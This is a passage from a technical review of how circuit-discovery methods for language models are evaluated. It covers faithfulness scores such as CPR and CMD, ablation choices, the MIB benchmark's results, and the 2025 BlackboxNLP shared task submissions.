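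Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit −2, and the circuit 2.5. The circuit recovers 4.5 of the 6 points between the empty circuit and the full model, so its faithfulness is 0.75.

Subtracting the empty circuit's logit difference matters more for some tasks than for others. When Hanna and colleagues asked GPT-2 small to name the country for a given capital, its average logit difference was 6.12 on the original prompts and −6.72 on the counterfactual ones. A circuit that gave both countries equal logits would therefore have a faithfulness of 0.52. On IOI, where they replaced the second "John" with a third name, the counterfactual logit difference was 0.03, so faithfulness is almost the same as the plain ratio of logit differences that Wang and colleagues used for their 87%.

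Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If a circuit leaves out the heads that oppose the right answer, its logit difference might be 6.4, which gives (6.4 + 2)/6 = 1.4. This circuit does the task better than the full model. That is a good result if the aim is to find the components that help, but if the aim is to explain the model, it is as large an error as a score of 0.6. According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers had used the word "faithfulness" for both aims, and sometimes searched for a circuit with one aim in mind and scored it by the other.

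### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues therefore use two scores. Both cover many circuit sizes, so a method's result doesn't depend on where someone sets the threshold for keeping an edge. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method selects when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges, then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. The benchmark approximates both areas by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joining the points with straight lines.

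The table shows two invented methods, with only four sizes to keep the arithmetic short. Method B adds the opposing heads last.

| | 0% of edges | 10% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Method B | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.23 |

Method B has the better CPR and the worse CMD. The effect can be much larger in real models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports CPR values as high as 3.20, meaning that circuits averaged more than three times the full model's recovery. Such circuits contain components that promote the right answer, but they poorly describe how the full model produces its own, weaker preference for that answer.

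Mueller and colleagues say that CMD favours methods that find any component with a strong effect, including a negative one. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) disputes this. A method that correctly gives an opposing component a large absolute score will put it in the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness and raises CMD.

A small example supports the objection. Suppose four heads contribute −0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 to faithfulness, for a total of 1. Adding the strongest heads first gives −0.8, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, which is an average distance of 0.9 from the full model. Adding the opposing head last gives 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.0, which reduces the average distance to 0.35. The second order therefore gets a better CMD score, even though the first starts with the most influential head. CMD penalizes a circuit that never includes the opposing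 heads, but it doesn't reliably reward finding them first.

A less obvious problem is that the score gives little weight to small circuits. Because $k$ runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with more than half of the model's edges carry half the weight, and those with less than 1% carry only about 1% of it. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, since larger ones are hard to interpret. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% onwards would have a CMD of about 0.014, which is nearly perfect. A method that recovered nothing until it had more than half of the edges would have a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits in the benchmark score between 0.68 and 0.75.

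### One size scale for nodes and edges

Some methods select whole components and others select edges, so "10% of the model" needs a common meaning. Mueller and colleagues count a component as all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of the numbers in a component's output vector, each edge counts in proportion:

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}.$$

Here $N_u$ is the set of entries in component $u$'s output, and $N_C$ is the set of entries in the circuit. Dividing by the number of edges in the model gives $k$. With this scale, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) could use CMD to test RelP on both nodes and edges in Llama 3.1.

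Under this rule, early components add many edges to a circuit. In GPT-2 small's graph of 32,491 edges, a head in the first layer feeds 409 later inputs, while a head in the last layer feeds two. A single first-layer head therefore exceeds a limit of 1% of the edges. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit take up 3,641 edges (11% of the model) when counted as whole nodes, but the same circuit takes up 1,041 (about 3%) when counted as a set of selected edges. This puts node-based methods at a disadvantage, which is reasonable if the aim is a precise circuit but is weak evidence of whether they picked the right heads.

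### How the ablation changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that anyone measuring faithfulness has to make:

1. how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or individual neurons;
2. whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths;
3. what to replace the activations with;
4. whether to ablate every token position or only some;
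5. whether to corrupt an original run or restore a counterfactual one;
6. whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

They then rescored the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had tested by replacing whole heads with averages at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, while ablating at every token position lowered it. Inserting activations from individual prompts with three unrelated names gave lower scores than inserting averages over such prompts, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. The same circuit scored above 100% under some combinations of these choices and below 0% under others.

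Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges at particular positions, so ablating the other edges at those positions tests their claim most closely. When the ablated activations were replaced with averages, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues suggest that scores like these would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident, and might have led them to include different edges.

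The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Averaging the two prompts' percentages gives (75% + 200%)/2, or about 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which also gives the lower figure for their circuit.

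A circuit can also match the full model on average while scoring far too high on some prompts and far too low on others. For the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

Miller and colleagues found similar problems with two other circuits. One recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they replaced activations with averages, the fully ablated model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because the replacement supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also fell to 0%. This doesn't refute the claim made by the circuit's developers, who had only wanted to find where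 the recall happens. It does show that the first ablation removes information while the second adds misleading information.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zeroing everything outside an IOI circuit tests whether the circuit can predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Replacing those activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only whether the circuit can pick the right one. Both tests are reasonable, but a single percentage can't report the results of both.

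### Overlap with hand-made circuits

Franco and colleagues evaluated ACC++ by measuring overlap with a hand-made circuit, which avoids ablation. But Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can contain most of a hand-made circuit's components and still be unfaithful. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for the greater-than task was only 51% faithful.

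Overlap with a reference circuit counts every component equally, so a circuit can score well while missing an essential one. In several tasks, a circuit without the edge from the input to the first MLP block can have nearly all the right heads and still fail to perform the task. The reference circuit for IOI doesn't include any MLP blocks.

Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits on tasks other than the ones they were found on. They measured overlap as the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Across pairs of tasks, overlap correlated with faithfulness (0.86), but mostly because circuits with almost no overlap failed and nearly identical ones worked. Between those extremes, overlap predicted little. The circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had an overlap of 0.58.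 The category circuit was 61% faithful on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

One advantage of overlap is that it can reveal missing components. A faithful circuit may still be incomplete if it omits both some heads that help the behaviour and some that oppose it, or if it contains only one of two components that can substitute for each other. In the category task, Hanna and colleagues found that the circuit from EAP-IG with KL divergence was fully faithful, while circuits from real patching scores were not. They urge caution about this result because EAP-IG may have missed important heads that lower performance. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by ablating random parts of both the circuit and the model and comparing the results, but this takes many runs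 and it isn't clear which parts to choose. Another test is to ablate the circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears, but removing only part of a circuit is often enough to make that happen.

### Models with a known circuit

Instead of using a hand-made reference, one can test a method on a model whose circuit is known in advance. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on transformers compiled with Tracr, which David Lindner and others introduced in 2023. Tracr sets the weights directly from a short program, without training, so one can read the circuit from the program.

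InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and others released in 2024, trains transformers to contain a chosen circuit. The training swaps activations between prompts and adjusts the weights until the circuit's components respond as planned and the others no longer affect the output. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for indirect object identification (IOI) and included it in their benchmark.

When the circuit is already known, one can score a method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true edges have scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three false edges have scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The true edge has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Ranking a true edge below false ones lowers the AUROC whether the edge helps or opposes the answer, so the AUROC also reflects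 how complete the recovered circuit is.

When true edges are rare, a recovered circuit can contain many false edges despite a high AUROC. In a graph with 32,000 false edges, an AUROC of 0.95 means that a true edge ranks, on average, below 1,600 false ones.

Even in a compiled model, which edges count as correct depends on how they are tested. One Tracr model computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An edge from the input to its second-layer head supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt of the same length. Zeroing the edge destroys this information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count if the test instead replaces its value with one from another prompt of the same length, because the position information stays the same.

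This explains why ACDC had scored poorly on these models when it used counterfactual activations. Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that matches counterfactual ablation as the reference, ACDC and two other methods recovered it perfectly.

Researchers can also use known circuits to check whether a test of circuits is sensible. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Claudia Shi and others turned three requirements into statistical tests: a circuit should preserve the model's behaviour, the behaviour should depend on it, and it should have no unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits built into synthetic models met the requirements, while those that researchers had found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

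### Token-removal tests

A map from attention rollout has no edges to keep or ablate, so researchers usually score it by deleting tokens. They remove the highest-ranked tokens, or replace them with a placeholder, and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. If the probability starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 as they remove the top one, two and three tokens, the drops are 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.57. A better map should produce a larger average drop. The opposite test keeps only the top tokens, which should be enough to preserve the answer if the map is good.

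These tests intervene only on the model's input, so two methods that rank the words identically get the same score even if one traces the information through the wrong layers.

Deleting words causes problems similar to those of ablating components. A sentence with missing words is unlike most of the training text, so the probability may fall because the input is strange. Removing one of two redundant words may have no effect. The result also depends on whether one deletes, masks or replaces a word.

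### Scoring single-run methods by patching

Measuring faithfulness is also a patching experiment, so a method that selects edges by their effect under a particular replacement has an advantage if the benchmark uses the same replacement. In MIB, circuits found with counterfactual activations scored better than those found with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because that search more closely resembled the evaluation.

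The disadvantage is greater for IFR because many of the edges it selects do generic work that is the same on both prompts. Replacing such an edge's value with its counterfactual value changes almost nothing, so keeping the edge adds almost nothing to faithfulness. If a 100-edge circuit contains 60 of these edges, it is about as faithful as the other 40 would be alone, but its size is still counted as 100. Zero ablation might show that the model needs those 60 edges, but the benchmark doesn't use it.

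Other attention-based methods do not fit the format of the 2025 shared task, for which Arad and colleagues required a score or a yes-or-no decision for nodes and edges. Rollout does not score nodes or edges. ACC++ has edges for where a head attends but none for what it copies, so running them as a circuit would make the heads attend to the right places but copy counterfactual information from them.

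A causal claim needs a causal test. Saying that certain edges produce an answer implies that the answer will survive when all other edges are ablated, and only an intervention can check this. The argument is convincing for any method whose output is presented as a circuit. If a method is meant only to show where information went on one run, low faithfulness doesn't refute it. The argument justifies intervening in general, not any particular kind of ablation, so a method that scores best under several kinds has a stronger case than one that scores best only under the kind used in its search.

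When a model's true circuit is known, AUROC can score a recovered circuit without ablation. On the IOI model that Mueller and colleagues trained, EAP had a higher AUROC with average activations than with counterfactual ones (0.78 against 0.73), although its faithfulness results were better with counterfactual activations. IFR matched one version of EAP-IG at 0.71. So at least part of the gap between methods in MIB probably comes from how the benchmark measures faithfulness.

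This evidence comes from one small model and isn't completely neutral, because the training that put the circuit there also relied on swapping activations. Mueller and colleagues note that the tasks in InterpBench are relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. A model trained to use only the planned components may also lack the backup heads and self-repair that make circuits in ordinary language models hard to find.

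## What the comparative benchmarks show

MIB tests ten circuit-finding methods on the same models, prompts and counterfactual inputs. All except IFR measure or estimate effects on the output. Ferrando and Voita had compared IFR with patching on IOI mainly by looking at which heads each method found and how long it took, so MIB is a harder test of whether IFR's edges are enough to produce the answer.

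### Tasks, models and test sets

MIB's four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple choice and ARC. In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts two numbers of up to two digits. In the multiple-choice task, it identifies the colour of an object described in the prompt, so it needs only to find the answer there and pick the right letter. ARC consists of grade-school science questions that require outside knowledge. Mueller and colleagues score its Easy and Challenge sets separately because Challenge is much harder for the models.

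The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues kept only model-task pairs with at least 75% accuracy, since it makes little sense to look for a circuit behind an ability the model lacks. They also excluded Qwen and Gemma from the arithmetic task because both models split numbers into single digits. Eleven pairs remain. Llama was tested on every task but GPT-2 only on IOI, so only IOI allows a comparison across all four models.

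Each prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, so nobody can improve a score by choosing a more convenient one. Researchers can download the public test set, but they have to upload their circuits to a leaderboard to get a score on the private one. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that do not occur in the public data. Each set has 1,000 prompts for IOI but only 50 for multiple choice, according to Arad and colleagues, so small differences on multiple choice could easily be due to chance.

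### How the methods compare

The table shows the published results for the methods that use counterfactual activations, together with IFR and random circuits. CMD measures the distance from the full model, so lower is better. The second-to-last column gives the plain average over all 11 combinations, including the four not shown. The last column gives the AUROC on the model with a known IOI circuit, where higher is better.

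| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Gemma | IOI, Llama | Arithmetic, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC Challenge, Llama | Average CMD | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – | 0.36 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
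| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Node attribution | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Node attribution with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – | 0.20 | – | – | 0.74 |
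| IFR | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Some scores are missing for the larger models because exact edge patching takes too long and uniform gradient sampling, the mask-learning method, needs too much memory.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution and mask-learning methods are best at finding circuits, and they rank the input version of EAP-IG first overall. The evidence that these methods beat random circuits is overwhelming, but the evidence that EAP-IG beats plain EAP is much weaker, at least by CMD. EAP-IG has the lower (better) score in four model-task combinations, EAP in three, and they tie in the other four. EAP-IG's better average comes from one combination, IOI in Qwen, where it scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. Without that combination, EAP would have a slightly better average.

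The two methods differ more on CPR, which is higher for circuits that do the task well. Averaging the scores that Arad and colleagues list gives 0.93 for EAP and 1.56 for the input version of EAP-IG. The extra gradients seem to help mostly with finding components that promote the right answer.

The activation version of EAP-IG has the best AUROC and the best or equal-best CMD on IOI in three of the four models. But on the ARC questions in Llama it does much worse than the input version, 0.30 against 0.11 on the Easy set and 0.37 against 0.22 on the Challenge set. It is also slower, because with five steps it needs 160 sets of gradients for the 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B, compared with five for the input version.

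Node attribution, which scores whole components, does much worse, and on ARC Challenge it is barely better than random. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to measuring circuit size in edges, because including a whole component adds many edges at once. But on multiple choice, node attribution with integrated gradients has a CPR of 1.71 in Gemma and 1.87 in Llama, higher than any of the edge methods. In those two cases, the added edges did not stop it from finding components that help.

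They also ran EAP with two other kinds of replacement activation: the average, and an optimal ablation, which is a constant learned to do as little damage as possible. On IOI in GPT-2, EAP's CMD was 0.29 with averages, 0.30 with optimal ablations and 0.03 with counterfactual activations, which the evaluation also uses. But the advantage of counterfactual activations depends a lot on the model and task. In Llama, EAP with averages scored 0.04 on IOI and 0.20 on ARC Challenge, close to its 0.01 and 0.18 with counterfactual activations.

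### Reading very small differences

Many of the best CMD scores lie between 0.00 and 0.05, where a difference of 0.02 is hard to interpret because CMD gives little weight to small circuits. A method that needed 1% of the edges to recover the behaviour would score about 0.007, and one that needed 5% would score about 0.035. In GPT-2 small, those circuits would have roughly 325 and 1,600 edges, a difference that would matter a great deal to anyone trying to read them. But the same 0.03 difference in CMD could also come from large circuits that are slightly better at the task than the full model.

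The CPR and CMD reported for exact edge patching on IOI in GPT-2 can't describe the same circuits. The CPR is 2.30, which means that faithfulness averages 1.30 above the full model's. The average distance from the full model, which CMD measures, would then have to be at least 1.30, but the reported CMD is 0.02. In general, if both scores came from one set of circuits, CPR could exceed 1 by no more than the CMD.

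The benchmark must therefore build a different set of circuits for each score. Presumably it ranks edges by signed effect for CPR, which leaves out edges that oppose the answer, and by absolute effect for CMD. This is reasonable because the two scores serve different aims. But a method that leads on both CPR and CMD has produced edge scores that can be used to build either a circuit that is unusually good at the task or one that is faithful to the model, rather than a single circuit that is both.

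### Why exact patching does not always win

Exact edge patching measures the effects that EAP and EAP-IG only estimate, but it does not always score better. It narrowly leads on IOI in GPT-2. In Qwen, it scores 0.49 on IOI, far worse than the approximations, and 0.36 on multiple choice, where EAP does better at 0.07.

Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they present as an experimental result. One is that they used fewer examples for exact patching because it takes so long. An easy check would be to run EAP on the same reduced set. If its score also became much worse, the number of examples would be the likely cause. In an earlier version of the paper, exact patching scored 0.56 on multiple choice in Qwen instead of 0.36. This suggests that its result there is not very stable, which is a hint in favour of this explanation.

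The other reason is that exact patching tests each edge separately, so it misses interactions between edges. But EAP estimates those same separate effects, so this limitation can't by itself explain why the estimates outperform exact patching. The errors in the estimates might happen to help. EAP-IG takes its gradients on partly corrupted prompts, where many activations have changed at once, so its scores may reflect some of the interactions that exact patching misses. That would not explain the result for plain EAP, which takes its gradients on the original prompt and still scores 0.15 in Qwen. Uniform gradient sampling considers many edges together, but as Mueller and colleagues point out, it does not come first either.

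The AUROC of 0.28 on the model with a known circuit is stranger. It means that exact patching ranked a true edge below a false one 72% of the time. Using too few examples would make the ranking noisier, which would move the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than far below it. Reversing the ranking would give 0.72, slightly better than the input version of EAP-IG. Node attribution has almost the same problem, with an AUROC of 0.30.

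A ranking this consistently wrong contains information about the circuit. The sign of the scores may be the cause. If many true edges have negative effects and the evaluation ranks negative scores lowest, a method could measure every effect correctly and still get a low AUROC. No one seems to have checked this explanation, which would also have to account for why EAP, with similar signs, scores 0.73.

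Random scores should have an AUROC of 0.5 on average, but they got 0.44 here, so chance alone can move the figure by several hundredths. The order of the methods that scored between 0.71 and 0.78 therefore probably means little. The AUROC order also differs from the CMD order. EAP with average activations has an AUROC of 0.78, well above the input version of EAP-IG, but its CMD is nearly three times as high.

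### Information flow routes

IFR has a higher CMD than every version of EAP in all 11 combinations. Its best result is 0.22 on arithmetic in Llama, close to the 0.18 for node attribution with integrated gradients. It scores 0.83 on IOI in the same model, so model size alone doesn't explain the weakness.

Random circuits score better than IFR in three of the 11 combinations (IOI in Gemma, IOI in Llama and ARC Challenge in Llama), and IFR leads by 0.03 or less in two others. Mueller and colleagues' claim that IFR is still significantly better than random circuits is therefore too strong. The earlier version of the paper added "in most cases", which fits the results better.

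The CMD score of 0.83 means that the circuit's faithfulness was below 0 or above 2 at some size. If faithfulness stayed between 0 and 2 at every size, it would never be more than 1 away from the full model's, and CMD could be at most 0.75. Sizes up to 50% of the edges would contribute at most 0.5. The benchmark's next size is 100%, where the distance is zero, so the straight line between those two sizes would add at most 0.25.

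The generic edges that IFR selects can't cause this on their own. A circuit made only of such edges would have a faithfulness of about 0 and a CMD of at most 0.75. IFR did worse, so it must have included edges that affect the choice of name and left out the ones that normally balance them. For instance, a circuit could keep the heads that oppose the right answer and lose some of the heads that support it. IFR wouldn't prevent this, because its scores don't depend on the answer.

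The figures for IFR also changed between versions of the paper more than those for EAP-IG did.

| IFR's CMD | April 2025 preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The scores for random circuits and the ARC results stayed the same. IFR is far behind EAP-IG in both versions, so the overall conclusion holds, but IFR figures should be quoted with their version. On multiple choice, the same method's score changed by 0.20, which is more than most of the differences between the leading methods.

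Some of the weakness may come from adapting IFR to the benchmark. MIB needs edges between components, which Ferrando and Voita's graph does not have, so Mueller and colleagues scored each edge by how similar the earlier component's output is to the later component's input. This is close to the original method, but it compares a head's output with the input of every later component instead of only with the sum it is part of.

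IFR's scores are also hard to compare across the model. The scores of all the edges into a node add up to 1, whether that node is essential or irrelevant, so an edge scoring 0.5 into an irrelevant node would outrank one scoring 0.1 into an essential node. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, encountered this problem when they tried to combine IFR with other methods. They rescaled the other methods' scores in the same way and built the circuits with a greedy search, which adds one edge at a time. IFR was still clearly weaker than EAP-IG, and they left it out of their final submissions.

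These results are limited evidence about attention-based circuit discovery in general, because IFR is the only such method in the benchmark. ACC++ came later, and Franco and colleagues instead evaluated it by how much its circuits overlapped with earlier ones.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing neural language models used MIB for a competition in 2025. Three teams submitted a total of eight circuit-finding methods. The teams combined existing scores, used existing scores to choose edges more carefully, or scored whole paths instead of edges. None of them proposed an entirely new way to score an edge from attention.

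#### Combining methods

Mondorf and colleagues reasoned that each method may favour different parts of the model, so combining methods would be more reliable. They tried three ways of combining them on IOI in GPT-2, IOI in Qwen and multiple choice in Qwen.

The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Averaging worked better than taking the highest score, which roughly keeps an edge if any method scores it highly, or the lowest, which keeps an edge only if all of them do.

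The sequential ensemble starts edge pruning, the form of mask learning that favours masks of exactly 0 or 1, from EAP-IG scores. It ranks the scores within each layer, converts the ranks into initial probabilities of keeping each edge, and then trains the masks for 1,000 steps. Since a mask runs from 0 to 1, it measures how much an edge matters but not whether it helps or hurts. Mondorf and colleagues restored the sign either by copying it from EAP-IG or by taking the gradient of an output measure with respect to the mask.

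The hybrid averages four sets of scores, three from the attribution methods and one from the trained masks. The table gives the results on the private test set, with CMD first and CPR second.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| Parallel | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
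| Hybrid | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |

Mondorf and colleagues say the hybrid has the lowest CMD and the highest CPR, but its average CMD of 0.03 only ties with EAP-IG's. Its gain is in CPR, mostly on IOI in GPT-2. Its advantage on multiple choice, 1.19 against 1.15, is too small to be meaningful, because a change of questions can move a score by 0.20. The parallel ensemble scored 0.79 on the 50 private questions and 0.99 on the 50 public ones.

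The tuning also favours the ensembles that use mask learning. Mondorf and colleagues chose the edge pruning settings by searching for the lowest CMD minus CPR on a validation set. This is legitimate because the test prompts are separate, but it optimised these ensembles for the two scores later used to judge them. EAP-IG had no comparable tuning.

#### Choosing edges more carefully

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Circuit Faithfulness via Better Edge Selection*, kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to build a circuit from them. They found that an edge can have a positive score on some prompts and a negative one on others. So they resampled the training prompts many times, recomputed each edge's score, and discarded the edges whose sign was unstable. This filter would discard an edge that averages 0.20 but often turns negative, and keep one that averages 0.15 but is always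 positive.

They also controlled the mix of supporting and opposing edges by filling a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the largest positive scores, and the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores.

Finally, they replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which chooses the whole set of edges at once. To see why this can help, suppose a circuit has room for two edges and has to grow backwards from the output, where the available edges score 5 and 2. Another edge, behind the weaker one, scores 9. A greedy search takes the 5 and then the 2, for a total of 7, while choosing both edges together gives the 2 and the 9, for a total of 11.

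Arad and colleagues call this submission's CMD scores especially strong and suggest that removing unstable edges may regularise the circuit, keeping it closer to the whole model. (Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov helped to organise the task and co-authored this submission, although it went through the private test set like the others.) The scores are less impressive than this description suggests. In their results, the submission beats the input version of EAP-IG by 0.01 in three combinations and is worse in three others. The difference is large on multiple choice in Llama, where the submission has a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

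Even the small gains are doubtful because the baseline scores in that comparison match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test set, whereas the submissions ran on the private one. Mondorf and colleagues report EAP-IG scores on the private set for three combinations, which allows a fairer comparison.

| | EAP-IG, private set (CMD / CPR) | Better edge selection, private set (CMD / CPR) |
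|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.02 / 1.89 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.01 / 1.71 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.05 / 1.15 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

On these three, careful edge selection did not improve on EAP-IG, but it may have helped in the larger models. On IOI in Llama, for example, its CPR was 2.39, compared with 2.08 for EAP-IG, although the EAP-IG score here comes from the public set.

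#### Scoring whole paths

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, scored complete paths from the input embeddings to the logits. Patching an edge changes every path that uses it. For example, if a head's output reaches the answer through both a name mover and a late MLP block, patching an edge into that head affects both routes. Their method, isolating path effects, changes the messages along a single path without changing the others. It can remove the path's effect or replace it with the one the path would have on the counterfactual prompt.

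On IOI in GPT-2, the method recovered the known circuit and scored among the best submissions, with a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24. Replacing a path's effect with its counterfactual value worked better than removing it, as Brunello and colleagues had expected. In Qwen, the two approaches did not differ significantly, and the results were poor in absolute terms, with a CMD of 0.57 and a CPR of 0.35 on IOI. In MIB, exact edge patching also did very well in GPT-2 and badly in Qwen. These results may have a common cause, such as stronger interactions between components in Qwen, but two methods and two models are not enough to establish one.

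Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the score. They did not compare computing time, which matters because the hybrid ensemble requires three attribution methods and a training run, while EAP-IG alone does about as well on CMD. They left the leaderboard open to later submissions.

### Where rollout stands

Neither MIB nor the shared task includes attention rollout, so neither compares it with attention-based circuit methods or activation patching. Rollout has separate scores from token-removal tests.

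Chefer, Gur and Wolf ran such a test on image classifiers by removing the highest-ranked patches first. Their gradient-weighted relevance did better than rollout, but rollout came much closer to it than raw attention did. When they removed the least relevant patches first, the gap between rollout and their method was small. So on images, multiplying attention across layers clearly improved on the attention weights of a single layer. On text, rollout did worse than ALTI in the same kind of test.

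AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends layer-wise relevance propagation with rules for the softmax and the products inside attention. It too outperformed rollout by a wide margin in input perturbation tests, including tests on a Llama 2 model and an image classifier. The Llama 2 result is more relevant here because a causal mask biases rollout towards the first token, and the usual image classifiers have no such mask.

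These scores rate rankings of tokens, not of components or edges, so one can't convert them into CMD or AUROC. But one could compare rollout, IFR and patching by their token rankings. Rollout already ranks tokens. For IFR, one could add up what reaches each input token along its routes, and for patching, one could patch the embedding of one token at a time. Deleting the highest-ranked tokens would then score all three methods on the same prompts, but it wouldn't measure how well IFR and patching identify heads.

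## Whether there is one circuit to recover

Comparisons between methods usually assume that each task has one circuit. Computing an AUROC requires a list of the true edges, and computing an overlap score requires a reference circuit. If several circuits could each produce the behaviour, two methods might find different ones and both be right.

### Many circuits that work

For example, suppose a network has three hidden neurons that each turn on when both inputs are on, and an output that turns on if at least one of the neurons does. Any one neuron is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, and so is any pair or all three, so there are seven error-free circuits. The three circuits with a single neuron are the smallest possible.

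In 2025, Maxime Méloux and others found the same problem in small networks trained on Boolean functions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Méloux's group checked every candidate explanation and found that many circuits made no errors, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size.

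Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They used a form of mask learning that sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit for IOI, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each scored the correct name above the other name on every prompt. They shared 96 (4.1%) of the 2,351 edges found in either circuit.

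Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect many such circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, the number of possible combinations grows much faster with the number of edges than the range of their totals does. With 30 edges that each add between 0 and 1, there are about 155 million ways to choose 15, and every total lies between 0 and 15. On average, more than 100,000 combinations have totals in each interval of 0.01. The argument holds only if contributions are roughly additive, and interactions in a real model can violate this condition.

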